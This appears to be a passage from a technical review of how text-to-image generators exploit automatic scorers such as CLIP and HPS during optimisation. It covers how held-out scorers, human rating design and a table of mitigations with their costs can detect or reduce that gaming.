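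HPS and Grounding DINO are fairly independent, since HPS learned from people's choices and Grounding DINO locates objects. When Hong and colleagues trained the smaller Janus-Pro on both, it scored 0.379 overall on WISE, compared with 0.359 for HPS alone and 0.329 for Grounding DINO alone. Adding the CLIP score to HPS similarly helped FLUX. But averaging two scores can't penalise a flaw, such as distorted structure, that neither scorer penalises.

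Many popular scorers are built on CLIP, including HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor, so using all three may provide much less information than three independent scores would.

In the experiments by Ba and colleagues, combining scorers brought no clear benefit. Training on weighted sums of CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP improved between 12.4% and 13.4% of pictures on all four scorers, compared with 13.7% for training on HP alone. This may be because CLIP and HPS match human judgements less well, rather than because the four scorers share features. None of these experiments changed only the amount of feature overlap, so they don't measure the harm from shared features, though it is a reasonable inference.

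Developers can also add scorers for faults they have already seen. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that checks each picture for unrequested garbled text. Other rewards compare the picture with one that the original generator made for the same prompt, which makes gradual drift, such as a shift towards photorealism, easier to notice than it would be from one picture. A single language model, Qwen3.6-27B, makes all of these checks and also supplies the checklist rewards used in training, so any type of error it tends to miss affects both.

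### Grading with a model that took no part

CLIP R-precision is a common automatic test of whether pictures match their prompts. For each picture, a CLIP model ranks the true prompt against other prompts, often 99 or more. The result is the share of pictures whose true prompt ranks first. As with TextNorm, a glossy finish that raises the score equally for all texts does not change the ranking.

The model that guided the optimisation should not also do the ranking. In the caption test with The Big Sleep, CLIP did far better than an older retrieval model on the pictures CLIP had helped to make. Researchers who generate three-dimensional objects from text took this precaution early. Dream Fields, a 2022 program, adjusted an object until views of it scored well with one version of CLIP. Its developers then measured R-precision with a different version.

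Checking the result with a second CLIP model can detect some kinds of gaming but not others. Adversarial patterns can transfer between networks, but the drawing test by Ganz and Elad showed that the faint ones found by a plain search often don't. Similar architectures may share more weaknesses, which would explain the high-scoring but unrealistic pictures from the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP-JEM.

Larger faults transfer more easily between CLIP models because they come from the training that all these models share. A picture with the prompt written across it will probably pass an R-precision test with any CLIP model that recognises written text. A picture with swapped colours will also pass if the other prompts are random, since none of them mentions the same objects. Adding prompts with rearranged words would make the test stricter, but only if the scorer can distinguish them from the original.

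A second scorer will overstate the improvement if its errors are even modestly correlated with the first scorer's. In the noisy-score example, the winning picture's lead consisted of 1.4 points of true match and 4.2 points of error. A second scorer with independent errors would show the correct gain of 1.4 points on average. With an error correlation of 0.5, it would show an average gain of 1.4 + 0.5 × 4.2 = 3.5 points, two and a half times the real improvement.

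It is therefore better to check with a different type of model, such as an object detector for counts and positions. A vision-language model is not necessarily independent, since some, such as LLaVA, use a CLIP image encoder. A scorer is also no longer held out once a developer uses it to choose between checkpoints, because picking the best of 20 checkpoints is a form of best-of-n selection. The final result then needs a scorer that was not used in that choice.

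Average scores can rise even when many pictures gain on one scorer and lose on another, so Ba and colleagues count the share of pictures that improve on every scorer at once. Training on HPS raised the HPS score of 88% of pictures, but only 8% improved on all four scorers.

### Asking people

Human judgement is the final check, but a badly designed test can also mislead. It should have separate questions for prompt match and appearance, as Nichol and colleagues used for GLIDE. Zhai and colleagues asked volunteers which picture they would rather receive, letting them weigh faithfulness against looks for themselves. The answers are useful for measuring overall preference, but they don't show whether a method follows prompts better or just makes prettier pictures.

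Both of those aims can fail if one method has an unfair advantage. The researchers should fix the prompts before they see any results, give each method the same number of attempts and tune each one equally well. They should also show the pictures in random order without naming the methods, and allow ties. The comparison should include the original generator, because doing better than a badly overoptimised method doesn't prove that the optimisation was worth doing.

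The number of prompts matters as well as the number of people. A preference near 50%, measured on n independent prompts with one vote each, has a standard error of √(0.25 / n), or about 7 percentage points for 50 prompts and 3 points for 300. More votes on the same 50 prompts make the result more precise for those prompts, but provide little information about how the method would do on others. MIRA's 55.75% against DNO on SDXL came from 50 prompts, so it is only weak evidence of a general advantage.

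Comparing single pictures can't reveal a loss of variety. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, each picture from the collapsed generator could look fine, and the loss was visible only across several pictures for the same prompt. Raters should therefore see small sets of pictures for each prompt as well as pairs.

Many teams now replace some of the raters with a language model, but its preference is just another proxy unless it is compared with people's. Zhai and colleagues told GPT-4o to avoid over-vivid colours, extreme sharpening and images that are entirely black or white. These are typical faults of DNO, so the wording may have favoured MIRA. However, people preferred MIRA to DNO 80.3% of the time, close to GPT-4o's 80.0%.

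### Measures and their costs

The table matches each kind of gaming with measures that reduced it in experiments. The projection is the only one of the two measures against written prompts that researchers tested on generated pictures.

| Kind of gaming | Measure | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pixel patterns | Averaging over distorted copies, as in AugCLIP | The search turned a dog into a cat instead of leaving it a dog | About eight times the image-encoder work with eight copies |
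| Faint pixel patterns | Robust encoder (CLIPAG) | Another model identified 32% of prompts instead of 1% | Five extra gradient steps per training update |
| Prompt written in the picture | "Forget to spell" projection | Far fewer pictures with detected text | 12 points of accuracy on ordinary pictures |
| Prompt written in the picture | Switching off attention heads (Dyslexify) | 17 to 22 points more accuracy on mislabelled pictures | Under 1 point on ordinary pictures, 8 to 30 points on reading words |
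| Distorted limbs and objects | ArtifactReward | Realism of 0.661 instead of 0.475 when training on HPS | Aesthetic grade of 0.58 instead of 0.65 |
| Attractive pictures that miss details of the prompt | TextNorm | Won 42 to 51% of comparisons on prompt match and lost 15 to 29% | Lost more comparisons on image quality than it won |
| Poor image quality after training on a detector | KL penalty, as in Flow-GRPO | DeQA of 4.01 instead of 2.77 | Longer training, with no loss of reward |
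| Near-identical pictures after training on PickScore | KL penalty, as in Flow-GRPO | Variety preserved | Longer training and 0.1 points of PickScore |
| One style after training on predicted aesthetics | Resetting active neurons, as in TDPO-R | Better results on other scorers at the same reward | An extra critic network |
| Lost subjects in a search over noise | Penalty on the pictures, as in MIRA | People preferred it to DNO in 80.3% of comparisons | Aesthetic gain of 0.28 instead of 3.68, at the same five minutes per picture |
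| Oily look and weaker prompt match after training on HPS | Adding the CLIP score | GenEval of 0.687 instead of 0.561 | HPS of 0.343 instead of 0.372 |
| Gains on one scorer at the expense of others | Pareto fronts and removal of weak scorers, as tested by Ba and colleagues | People preferred it to a weighted sum in 80% of comparisons | Two hours of preparation and 3% more time per step |
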